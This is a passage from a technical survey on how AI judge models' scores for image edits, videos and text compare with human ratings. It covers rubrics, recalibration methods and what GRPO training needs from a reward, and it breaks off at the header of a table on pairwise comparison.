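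They also compared the judge's scores under a shared version of the rubric with human ratings of 900 drawings. The rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for an automatic aesthetic score and 0.55 for CLIP. This is good evidence that the judge ranks drawings much as people do, but rank correlation doesn't measure whether its scores are too high or too low. They didn't test the same judge without the band descriptions, so the results don't show how much the descriptions contributed.

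### SIA's label table

Alimohammadi and colleagues ask the judge to compare each change in the new image with the change in the example and choose one of three labels. A fixed table then gives the score range.

| What the judge observes | Score if the user wanted this edit | Score if the user wanted to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Same change as in the example | 9–10 | 1 |
| Same aspect changed, but differently | 5–7 | 4–6 |
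| No change | 1 | 9–10 |

If the example adds round sunglasses and the user wants them, a result with the same sunglasses scores 9 or 10, one with a different style scores 5 to 7, and one without sunglasses scores 1. A program also caps the average score for the wanted edits at 2 if the judge detected none of them, and at 5 if it detected fewer than half.

The table didn't make the three judges agree. Gemma 3 was still far more lenient than the others toward the Edit Transfer method, probably because it reported finding 62% of the wanted edits, while Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 reported only 18%. The judges used the same conversion from labels to numbers but disagreed about what was in the pictures. A person can settle that kind of disagreement by looking at the pictures, which is harder when the judges give only scores, such as a 6 and a 2.

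There is some evidence that scores are accurate at the ends of the scale. In a related test with a slightly different scoring procedure, Alimohammadi and colleagues submitted the unedited query image. The Qwen judge's scores were almost exactly right, at 1.09 for applying the wanted edits and 10.00 for both leaving out the others and preserving the image.

Scores in the middle of the scale are less certain. In the second user study, people received similar descriptions of the scores, with a middling score for the right type of edit in the wrong form. Qwen still rated the copy-and-remove method almost two points higher than people did, though people rated only a few examples.

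### A rubric that raised scores for video

In *REWARDVERSE*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled test on generated videos. They use "scalar drift" to mean scores that bunch together or shift when the prompt changes, and they propose rubrics as a remedy. Their rubric is a weighted list of themes with tips for scoring each one. It lists what the judge should look at but doesn't necessarily describe what a score of 3 looks like.

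Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 240 videos from 1 to 5, with and without a rubric. With each setup, the researchers tried both a decimal score written by the model and an expected score computed from its probabilities. Human ratings averaged 3.65.

| Rubric | Type of score | Standard deviation | Offset | Pairs without a tie, of 240 | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Written decimal | 0.20 | +1.10 | 58 | 93.1% |
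| Yes | Written decimal | 0.28 | +1.00 | 76 | 73.7% |
| No | Expected score | 0.26 | +0.55 | 239 | 79.5% |
| Yes | Expected score | 0.47 | +0.77 | 240 | 75.4% |

When the judge wrote decimal scores, the rubric reduced the offset by only a tenth of a point. With expected scores, the rubric nearly doubled the spread but increased the offset by more than 0.2 points. The judge also ordered about nine fewer pairs correctly, which could be chance.

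Results for the 16 separate criteria are also mixed. With expected scores and no training, a fixed rubric lowered the average Pearson correlation from about 0.36 to about 0.31 but raised the average rank correlation from 0.23 to 0.27. The rubric's only clear benefit for this judge was a wider spread of scores. Rewording the instructions moved the scores by 0.20 standard deviations with the rubric and 0.18 without it, so the rubric didn't make them steadier.

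Gemini 3.1 Pro was too harsh even without a rubric, with an offset of −0.40 on about 1,000 videos. Adding a rubric made it harsher, with an offset of −0.58, but raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.56. It also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.50 to 1.16.

With the rubric, Gemini's ranking of the edits moved closer to the human ranking, but its average score moved further from the human average. The published figures still imply that its mean squared error fell by at least 0.5, because its scores had been much too spread out for their modest correlation with human ratings. Someone who looked only at the gap between the averages would wrongly conclude that the rubric had made the scores less accurate.

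### What training added

Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen both to write a rubric for each request and to score videos with it. The training used 480 pairs of videos with human scores, 30 for each of the 16 criteria. One part of the training loss was

|(S_better − S_worse) − human gap| / 4

where S is the judge's score for each video and 4 is the length of the scale. This penalizes gaps of the wrong size, but adding a point to both scores leaves it unchanged.

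Even so, the offset fell. With rubrics written for each request, the model scored videos 0.61 points too high before training and 0.16 points too high after it (95% interval 0.01 to 0.31). One likely reason is that scores are capped at 5. When most scores are just below the cap, the model can do little to widen the gaps between videos except by scoring the worse videos lower. The offset shrank on only ten of the 16 criteria.

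The rank correlation also rose, from 0.22 to 0.46, so both the ranking and the average level improved. But the standard deviation of the scores grew from 0.46 to 1.33. With that much extra spread and the reported correlations, the mean squared error fell only if the human ratings had a standard deviation above about 1.1.

The comparison before and after training doesn't isolate the rubric's effect, because the model used a rubric both times. A separate comparison tested every version on the same 480 pairs. The average Pearson correlation was 0.44 when the model trained without a rubric, 0.46 with fixed rubrics and 0.53 with rubrics tailored to each request. Fixed rubrics added little beyond training itself. This comparison measured only correlation, so it doesn't show how either kind of rubric affected the offset.

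### A locked rubric for text

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) test RULERS, a method for scoring text that is separate from Ran and colleagues' RULER. A language model first converts a human rubric into a checklist with descriptions of the score boundaries. The researchers then lock the checklist so that the judge uses the same version for every text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence that a program can check against the text. Finally, a mapping fitted on 200 human-rated texts converts the results into scores.

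Their measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It penalizes each disagreement by its squared size, so both order and level affect it. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Method | Student essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
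| Rubric not locked | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| No cited evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| No matching to the human score distribution | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Plain rubric prompt | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| Plain rubric prompt with fitted mapping | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |

Removing any part of the method lowered agreement on all four datasets, but only the drop from 0.614 to 0.504 on text written from data clearly exceeds the margin of error.

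The last row of the table helps separate errors in ordering the texts from an average offset in the scores. It uses the original rubric in an ordinary prompt and applies the same kind of mapping to the scores. The mapping should remove most of the average offset from both methods, so the full method's remaining lead probably comes mainly from ordering the texts better. The lead is large for both kinds of essay and small for the other two datasets. Part of it may come from the mapping, which uses several measurements per text from the full method but only one score from the plain prompt.

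The table has no row for the checklist and its score descriptions without any fitting to human ratings. The version without distribution matching still used a regression fitted to those ratings. The experiment therefore supports using a detailed, fixed rubric to get more informative scores, but it doesn't show that the descriptions alone correct the level of the scores.

### Scored examples in the prompt

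A scored example could show a judge what a score of 4 looks like when words don't describe it well. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested the idea on text. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave scores from 1 to 10 to four answers for each of about 1,750 questions. It got a question right if only the correct answer received the highest score.

With one scoring call per answer, accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% when the prompt included a scored good answer to another question, and 73.8% with a scored bad answer. An example from an unrelated category gave the same 72.4% as a good answer from the right category, so the example apparently didn't have to be similar to help. These gains are small given a margin of error of about two points. When the judge averaged eight scores per answer, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a scored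 bad answer.

Adding one sentence about the relevant criterion, such as whether the mathematics is correct, worked better, raising accuracy to 74.7% with one call and 83.6% with eight.

The experiment measures only how the judge ranks answers. The judge scored all four answers to a question next to the same example, so the results would not show whether the example raised or lowered the scores overall. The example's score also came from the judge rather than from people. If a judge gives an 8 to an answer that people would rate 6, putting that 8 in the prompt may teach the judge to repeat the error.

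A fairer test of the judge's overall scoring level would use examples rated by people and compare the judge's average offset from human scores with and without them. It would also need to vary the example's score. In earlier tests, judges of text tended to give scores close to the one attached to a reference answer, and small vision-language models gave answers that followed numbers printed on photographs. If a judge scores too high, an example rated 3 might lower its average simply by pulling every score toward 3, which would make its scores more accurate for bad edits but less accurate for good ones.

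### Reference outputs

A judge can place an edit on the rating scale without giving it a number, by comparing it with reference outputs that people have already rated. The judge only has to get the order right. Suppose people have rated four versions of the silk-shirt edit 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the judge ranks a new version above the first two and below the other two, the new version belongs between 4 and 6, even if the judge would have scored it 8.

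Comparing an edit with a single reference can only show whether the edit is better or worse. If the reference has no human rating, the comparison can at best improve how the judge ranks edits. References also take a lot of work to collect, since a fair comparison needs rated versions of the same edit for every new image and instruction.

The method fails if the judge's comparisons are unreliable. Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B compare 48 pairs of videos in both orders. Its verdict changed with the order in 79% of pairs without a rubric and in 56% with one. Even with the rubric, a judge this inconsistent couldn't reliably place an edit among several references.

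### Too strict, too general or unable to see

An instruction to be strict may replace inflation with deflation. For example, CommerceGen-Studio tells the judge to choose the lower score when unsure. If 7 and 8 seem equally appropriate, this rule lowers the score by half a point on average compared with choosing at random. That would help a judge that inflates scores, but it would make an accurate judge too harsh and a harsh one harsher. The risk is real, since Gemini deflated scores more with a rubric than without one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the HumanEdit edits about a point too low with a prompt that described the scores.

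Stricter rules don't necessarily improve training either. Ran and colleagues trained a drawing model with a stricter rubric that capped crude drawings at 0.6 on most visual items. The model's final score was 0.536, compared with 0.693 with their usual rubric. It learned to write words from the request inside the picture, even though the stricter rubric penalized this. That rubric also dropped the items on style, so the comparison doesn't show that strictness caused the problem.

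Anchors can also be too general. A rule that takes off points for any change outside the requested object works for removing a car, but not for turning the whole photograph into a watercolor. A general instruction to score lower would have a similar problem on the HumanEdit photos, where GPT-5-mini scored object removals only slightly too high but changes in the number of objects about a point too high.

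One option is to use a separate rubric for each request. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, training with these tailored rubrics produced better drawings than training with one shared rubric, scoring 0.693 versus 0.660 on illustrations and 0.683 versus 0.591 on icons. These scores came from the shared rubric, which if anything should have favored the model trained on it.

But tailored rubrics can make scores harder to compare across requests. If the rubric for a castle is stricter than the one for a bicycle, a 0.7 for the castle may represent better work than a 0.7 for the bicycle. Like any offset that varies by instruction, the difference in strictness matters most when someone applies one cutoff to edits from many instructions.

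Written anchors help least when the judge doesn't detect the defect. Given a rubric and expected scores, Qwen2.5-VL-7B overrated videos by 1.68 points for pacing and 1.64 for consistency between frames, but underrated them by 0.23 for rhythm. There were only 15 videos per criterion, but Tang and colleagues think the model misses small faults that develop over time. In image editing, the ImagenWorld judge was lenient about unreadable text. A rule that garbled lettering scores no more than 4 won't help if the judge mistakes the lettering for readable text.

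Requiring a judge to cite evidence can catch some errors. In Hong and colleagues' method, a program can check whether a quotation appears in the essay. An image judge could mark where it found a defect, but a program can't confirm the defect as easily, and the marks wouldn't show any defects the judge missed.

Testing the judge on deliberately damaged edits would at least identify the cause of an inflated score. For example, if the judge describes garbled lettering on a sign and still gives the edit an 8, a clearer anchor may help. If it describes the same lettering as perfect, the remedy is a better judge or a closer view of the sign.

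## Correcting scores against human ratings

Rubrics and examples change what the judge writes, whereas recalibration converts its scores afterwards, using edits that people have also rated.

### Four conversion rules

The simplest rule subtracts the judge's average offset from each score. In the running example, where people rated four edits 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the judge gave them 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5, this produces 4.25, 4.75, 5.25 and 5.75. The average now matches the human average, but the scores are still too close together.

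A fitted line also corrects the spread. The line with the smallest squared error passes through the point where both averages meet, and its slope is

slope = correlation × (human standard deviation / judge standard deviation)

In the running example, this gives the line human = 4 × judge − 26, which recovers the human ratings exactly.

Both rules preserve the judge's ranking of the edits, as long as the line has a positive slope, but neither can separate edits that the judge scored the same. If the judge had rounded its scores to 7, 8, 8 and 9, the best-fitting line would give 2, 5, 5 and 8, although people rated the two middle edits 4 and 6.

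Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never goes down, so it can follow a curve. It sorts the human ratings by the judge's score and averages neighboring ratings wherever a later one is lower. If the ratings in the judge's order were 2, 6, 4 and 8, it would return 2, 5, 5 and 8. The two middle edits would then be tied, although the judge scored them differently.

Quantile matching, also called equipercentile equating, gives each judge score the human rating at the same position in the distribution. If a quarter of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and a quarter of the human ratings are 2 or lower, a 7 becomes a 2. The method ignores which rating belongs to which edit. If humans rated four edits 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the judge ranked them exactly backwards, quantile matching would assign every rating to the wrong edit, with a mean squared error of 20. Isotonic regression would give all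 four edits a 5, with a mean squared error of 5.

### The essay audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested three of these rules on Brazilian exam essays, scored from 0 to 1000. The researcher preregistered the audit's main hypotheses but added this test later, so it is exploratory. Each rule used up to 100 human-scored essays. The error was measured on 400 other essays and averaged over 12 judges and 200 random splits.

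| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the offset | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the offset | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the offset | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a line | 100 | 154 |
| Match quantiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough for most of the improvement. The line did slightly better than the offset, but the difference is too small to be reliable.

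The corrected scores are still not very accurate. The published figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would give an error of about the same size. The uncorrected judges had a larger error than that, and the line's error was only 14% smaller. Fitting the line to more essays wouldn't help much, because the judges' average correlation with the human scores was about 0.52, and the best possible line at that correlation has an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or 154.

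The paper attributes the poor result for quantile matching to overfitting, but one can predict it from the same figures without assuming any overfitting. Scores with the same average and spread as the human scores have a root-mean-square error of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), or about 176 here, where σ is the human standard deviation and ρ the correlation. Whenever the correlation is below 0.5, matching the human spread gives a larger squared error than giving every edit the average human score. This matters for image edits because judges' correlations with people on single edits from one good editor have ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6.

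The audit also counted how often Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, made wrong decisions compared with human ratings at a pass mark of 600. Before correction, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Subtracting an offset based on 100 essays changed these shares to 10% and 16%, which reduced total errors from 57% to 26%. Fitting a line gave the same result.

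Some of those errors may be in the human scores, since each Brazilian essay has only one. For a rough comparison, in a set of English essays with two trained raters, one rater failed essays that the other had passed in 4% of cases. The median for uncorrected judges was 66%.

### Quantile matching on a five-point scale

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about quantile matching in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They compared 17 correction methods using four main judges and five text datasets with ratings from 1 to 5. Their version of quantile matching updates its rule after each new human rating. The table shows median results on held-out items, with the uncorrected values calculated from the published percentage improvements. The third column is the earth mover's distance, the average distance scores would have to move for the judge's distribution to match the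 human one.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

All three corrections reduced the error by similar amounts. Quantile matching was clearly better only at reproducing the human distribution, which it is designed to do. Isotonic regression made the distributions differ more, because averaging pulls scores toward the middle.

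The small lead in absolute error may partly reflect how the methods were tested. For methods that learn one rating at a time, the figures appear to come from the best point in each run, chosen using the same held-out ratings that measure the error. Isotonic regression was fit only once, so its figure involved no such choice.

A line or isotonic regression is better for estimating how people would rate each edit, while quantile matching is better for estimating what share of edits people would rate 4 or higher, provided the new edits resemble the rated ones.

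Correction also made a small judge look almost as accurate as a large one. Averaged over all methods, the gap in mean absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 fell from about 0.14 points to 0.02. But the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494, so the corrections didn't make judges better at choosing between two answers.

### When correction lowers agreement

A correction can also damage the ranking. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a jury from ten language models that grade text. For each item, the system predicts which judges are most reliable and averages their scores. The researchers then applied isotonic regression to each judge's scores on each dataset and rebuilt the jury from the corrected scores.

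The jury's Kendall correlation with human ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for whether answers stuck to their sources, but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for the completeness of summaries. Some weak judges ended up with the same score for every item in a dataset, so those items could no longer be ranked. Isotonic regression should do this when a judge's ranking is unrelated to the human one, but it can also merge scores that contained some information.

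After correction, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation with human ratings of completeness fell in each of the three datasets, sometimes only slightly. The largest drop was from 0.62 to 0.54, in a dataset where many 5s became 4s. Yet across the three datasets combined, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.51. This is probably because correcting each dataset separately created ties within it but put the three on a more similar scale. Correcting image-edit scores separately for each type of instruction could likewise lower the correlation within each type and raise it overall.

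### One scale for different requests

Correcting scores separately for each type of instruction takes many human ratings. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi et al., 2026) avoids this by using yes-or-no criteria as a common standard. The paper's task is search, where a language model judges how well documents answer a query. The judge first compares documents for the same query, which gives each one a score that is meaningful only within that query. It then answers five questions about each document, from whether it is on topic to whether it is thorough.

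Item response theory, which testing organizations use to compare students who took different exams, connects the two. For a document with comparison score θ, the chance of passing a criterion is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(τθ + α − β)))

Each criterion has a difficulty β and sharpness γ that are the same for every query, and each query has a shift α and stretch τ that are the same for all its documents. If most of a query's documents pass even the hard criteria, its α is high and all its documents move up together. Because τ is always positive, the order of documents within a query never changes.

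The researchers built this scale from the judge's answers alone and used human grades only to test it. Across queries, the rank correlation between the average score and the average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The method also estimates from each score how likely a person is to find the document useful. On average, these estimates differed from the actual share of "useful" grades by about five percentage points.

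An editing version would replace the queries with edit instructions and use questions such as whether the requested change is visible and whether the background is intact. Schmidt and colleagues tested the method only on search. It also can't detect a judge's uniform bias toward "yes", since that raises the whole scale, so the overall score level would still have to be checked against a sample of human ratings.

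### Correcting an average

A benchmark usually needs an editor's average score, and correcting an average is easier than correcting each edit. People rate a random sample of the editor's output, and then

corrected average = judge's average on all edits − judge's average offset on the sample

Suppose a judge averages 8.0 on 1,000 edits. People also rated 100 of those edits, and the judge's scores for these average 2.0 points too high, so the corrected average is 6.0. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.15. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, averaging those 100 ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.2. Without the judge, it would take about 178 human ratings to match the corrected average's precision.

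How much the judge helps depends on the criterion. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's scores on some criterion have a standard deviation of 1.5 but no relation to those ratings, the differences between the two have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5. The standard error is then 0.25, compared with 0.2 from the human ratings alone, so ignoring the judge would be better.

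*Who Drifted* uses the same principle to monitor text quality cheaply, with a strong judge as the reference instead of people. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores every item, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a sample. Versions of this monitor detected a drop in quality at 21% to 43% of the cost of using the strong judge throughout. The cheap judge missed some problems with verbosity and complexity, the criteria on which two stronger judges also agreed least. Pooling all topics also hid problems. A monitor that did this never raised an alarm when a mild drop affected only one topic and the cheap judge missed it.

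### Training a judge on the target scale

Another option is to train the judge to score on the desired scale from the start. Two projects have tried this for image edits, but neither appears to have trained on human ratings.

Ye and colleagues made ImgEdit-Judge by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 200,000 ratings of edits. The ratings apparently came from GPT-4o, so the judge would learn any offset that GPT-4o has. On 60 images, the judge's score was within one point of the human score almost 70% of the time, more often than GPT-4o mini's or the original Qwen model's.

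That result is hard to interpret on a scale of 1 to 5. A judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every human rating of 2, 3 or 4, which would be 60% of all ratings if people used all five equally. With only 60 images, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. A judge could also be within a point most of the time while scoring almost every edit slightly too high.

The training data contained a balanced mix of scores. This helps a judge learn what bad edits look like, but the judge may also learn to treat bad edits as common. If most edits from a modern editor are good, the judge could then give too many low scores to edits that are hard to rate.

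Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ADIEE*, used rules to score more than 100,000 training examples. The unedited input image gets 0, because editors often fail by returning it unchanged. The intended result from an existing editing dataset gets 1. In a series of three edits, the image gets 1/3 after the first and 2/3 after the second. An image with extra, unrequested edits gets 0.5.

The first two rules are easy to defend, but the others are conventions. People may not think an image with one of three requested changes deserves exactly a third of the marks. The researchers also gave 0 to every edit from four weaker editors, though they acknowledged that some deserved a higher score. A judge trained on these labels could learn to recognize a weak editor's style and mark down good edits that resemble it.

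The trained judge, based on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, ranks edits fairly well. On ImagenHub, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.345, compared with 0.036 for the untrained model, 0.382 for GPT-4o and 0.418 between human raters. On AURORA-Bench, another set of rated edits, its correlation was 0.473, compared with 0.404 for GPT-4o. The other tests measured pairwise accuracy, which also depends only on the order of the scores, so none of the results show whether the scores are too high or too low.

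Chen and colleagues also used the judge to improve MagicBrush, an image editor. The judge's average score for the editor rose from 5.90 to 6.43 out of 10. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new version 42% of the time and the old one 32%, and the rest were ties. These preferences confirm that the editor improved, but they don't establish that human ratings would also rise by half a point.

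Either judge could still be recalibrated afterwards. The rule-based labels would then serve mainly to teach the judge to rank edits, and human ratings would set the overall level of its scores.

### How many human ratings are enough?

For subtracting an offset, the answer follows from a short calculation. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of s around their average, the expected error after using n rated examples is about

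s × √(1 + 1/n)

With s at 159, this gives errors of 167, 162 and 160 for 10, 30 and 100 essays, matching the audit's results. Even an unlimited number of essays would leave an error of 159.

When the offset is small, correcting it with too few human ratings can make the scores less accurate. Subtracting an offset of b removes b² from the mean squared error, but estimating the offset from n rated images adds s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the judge's errors. The correction therefore helps on average only when n is greater than (s/b)². ImagenWorld's judge was 0.08 points too harsh on a five-point scale, and its errors had a standard deviation of 0.85, so a correction would need more than about 113 rated images to help on average. For an offset of 0.7 points with the same standard deviation, two would be enough.

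More flexible rules need more data, but the benefit of extra ratings still shrinks quickly. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 200 ratings gave about the same error as using all of them, and stopping after 100 was about 2% worse. For methods fitted all at once, ten times as many ratings reduced the error by only 4.3%.

These numbers apply to each rule separately, so a benchmark with six types of edit and three criteria would need 1,800 ratings to set all 18 offsets at 100 ratings each. Separate offsets are worth the extra ratings only where they clearly differ, as they did between removing objects and changing their number on the HumanEdit photos. In the text experiments, no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric.

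### When editors outgrow the rated examples

A correction fitted to older editors may fail on a better one. In the running example, the judge gave every human-rated edit a score of 8.5 or less. If it gives a new edit a 9, there are no human ratings at that score to base the correction on.

| Rule | Corrected score for a judge score of 9 |
|---|---|
| Subtract the offset | 6.25 |
| Line | 10 |
| Isotonic regression | 8 |
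| Quantile matching | 8 |

The last three rules all fit the original four edits perfectly, but they give different scores to the new one. Isotonic regression and quantile matching can't go above the highest human rating in their data, which is 8, so every better edit also gets an 8. The line continues upward, so a judge score of 9.5 would become 12, which is off the scale.

A fitted line can also understate progress within the range of the data. Suppose the human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.5, with all the noise coming from the judge. If a new editor's work is two points better by human ratings, the judge's average rises by only one point. The line has a slope of 0.5, so the corrected average rises by half a point. The line predicts human ratings of single edits from the old mix well because it pulls its predictions toward the old average, but it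 also pulls the better editor's corrected scores toward that average.

The nearest direct evidence comes from essay scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that each judge's severity differed by up to 0.84 human standard deviations between the Brazilian essays and English ones. Replacing the five-part rubric with a single overall score changed severity on the Brazilian essays by up to 0.79. A new prompt therefore needs a new correction, as does a new version of the judge.

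If people rate a fresh random sample of 100 of the new editor's edits, the average difference between their ratings and the judge's scores can correct the editor's average score without relying on the old correction. This works however much better the new editor is than earlier ones. Correcting the scores of individual edits above the old range requires human ratings of edits above that range.

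## Which uses need absolute scores, and when comparing pairs is enough

If a judge scores all four versions of the silk-shirt edit three points too high, the error doesn't change which version is best, but it can affect whether that version seems good enough to publish. The table sorts common uses of a judge by what they require.

| Use | What the scores must get right | Errors that do damage |
|---|---|---|
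| Applying a pass mark | Level near the mark | Anything that moves an edit across the mark |
| Filtering training data with a fixed cutoff | Level, for every type of instruction | Offset, compression |
| Keeping the best fifth of a dataset | Order across instructions | Offset that varies by instruction |
| Comparing scores from different papers | The same level in each paper | A different judge, prompt or formula |
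| Ranking editors on the same instructions | Order of the averages | Offset that varies by editor, curved scale |
| Choosing the best of several edits | Order within one instruction | Ties, wrong order |
| Training on several attempts at one instruction | Relative size of the gaps between attempts | Ties, noise, curved scale |

Comparing scores across papers is the easiest of these uses to get wrong. On GEdit-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1 each scored Step1X-Edit at least 0.7 points higher than OmniGen. But OmniGen's score from Qwen2.5-VL-72B (6.35) is close to Step1X-Edit's score from GPT-4.1 (6.44), so someone who found those two numbers in separate papers would think the editors were about equal.

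Some developers check a judge's absolute scores and its rankings separately. *ACE-LoRA* (2026), a paper on teaching an image-editing model new tasks one after another, compared its judge with experts on 90 edits. It measured how often the judge's score was within a point of the experts' score, and how often the judge ranked pairs of edits in the same order as the experts. For overall scores, the order matched 83% of the time. The paper added the ranking test because the judge and the experts might use the scale differently, particularly for partly successful edits.

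### Training on several attempts at one instruction

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, an editor makes several attempts at the same instruction. The training program then converts each attempt's reward r into an "advantage", which determines how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge's scores follow a straight line, r = a + b × q, where q is the human rating and b is positive. The group mean is then a + b × mean(q), and the standard deviation is b × std(q). Subtracting the mean removes a, and dividing by the standard deviation removes b, which leaves

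advantage = (q − mean(q)) / std(q)

A shared offset and a linear compression therefore do not change the advantages. In the running example, the human ratings (2, 4, 6 and 8) and the judge's scores (7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5) both produce advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. An offset that varies by instruction also cancels, because every attempt in the group uses the same instruction.

*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) notes that there is no such guarantee when the change isn't linear. If the judge scored the four edits 5, 8, 8.5 and 9, their order would still be correct, but the advantages would be −1.69, 0.24, 0.56 and 0.88. Training would then encourage the edit that people rated 4, even though that rating is below the group's average.

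The exception is a group of two, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The better attempt gets 1 and the worse one −1, whatever their scores, so a pointwise judge only ranks the two attempts, as a pairwise judge would.

If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the editing model can't learn anything from that group. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which trains editors with two separate rewards, skips groups in which neither reward varies.

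Near-ties can be worse than ties. Suppose four attempts are equally good and the judge scores them 8.01, 8.00, 8.00 and 7.99. The first gets an advantage of 1.41 and the last −1.41, both larger in magnitude than any in the running example. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and blames it for a failure observed when training text-to-image models. With UnifiedReward as the judge, scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark.

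Compression makes this more likely if the judge's noise doesn't shrink along with its scale. Suppose the standard deviation within a group is 2 for human ratings and 0.5 for the judge's noise. Without compression, noise accounts for about 6% of the variance in the judge's scores. If the judge's scores rise by only a quarter of a point for each human point, noise accounts for half, and dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't reduce that share.

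One remedy is not to divide. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved the quality and variety of text when the reward was a learned score. The offset still cancels, but compression no longer does, so a group with compressed scores has less influence on training. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends another remedy, which is to drop prompts whose results all score about the same.

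Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A pairwise judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 5.84% on their own text-to-image benchmark and fewer signs of the training failure.

Win rates, however, don't measure how much the images differ. A judge that orders four images consistently always gives them rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whether the images are nearly identical or very different. If the images are equally good and the verdicts are nearly random, the win rates are noise too. Comparing every pair also takes more computation, since a group of 12 needs 66 comparisons instead of 12 scores.

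The overall level of the scores can still affect this kind of training indirectly. UniWorld-V2 filters out groups whose scores are high and nearly equal, so if the judge inflates its scores, the filter would remove some groups that the editor could still learn from.

### Choosing the best of four answers

To choose the best of several edits, a judge must correctly rank the results of the same instruction. Its overall correlation with reference scores can be a poor guide to whether it does, as Landesberg (2026) shows for text in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

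Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores). Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones, so much of the judge's correlation with the reference scores could come from telling these prompts apart. That ability doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg measures the practical value of the scores as

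recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

where each term is an average reference score. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. If random picks averaged 0.70 and the best answers 0.90, its picks would average about 0.74. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges with isotonic regression, their overall correlations rose by 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

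The choice of test items can hide the problem. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at separating the original four answers.

Asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly helped in one test but not in another. On 7,000 pairs, comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5 had scored two answers equally but their reference scores differed, comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

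But when GPT-5 had to pick the best of four by comparing all six pairs, recovery was 68.6%, below the 79.8% from pointwise scores. GPT-4.1 mini's recovery likewise fell, from 26.2% with pointwise scores to 12.3% with comparisons. Comparing pairs also took more than twice as many tokens as pointwise scoring. These tests used only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1 mini, so they are weak evidence that comparison is worse, but they show that success on single pairs may not carry over to choosing among four.

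### GenArena's case for pairwise comparison

The main argument for comparing image edits instead of scoring them comes from GenArena. Li and colleagues tested the same judges both ways on two sets of human preferences, the editing part of GenAI-Bench and Luo and colleagues' EditReward-Bench (which GenArena calls EditScore-Bench). The table shows pairwise accuracy.

| Judge | EditScore-Bench, scoring | EditScore-Bench, comparing | GenAI-Bench, scoring | GenAI-Bench, comparing |
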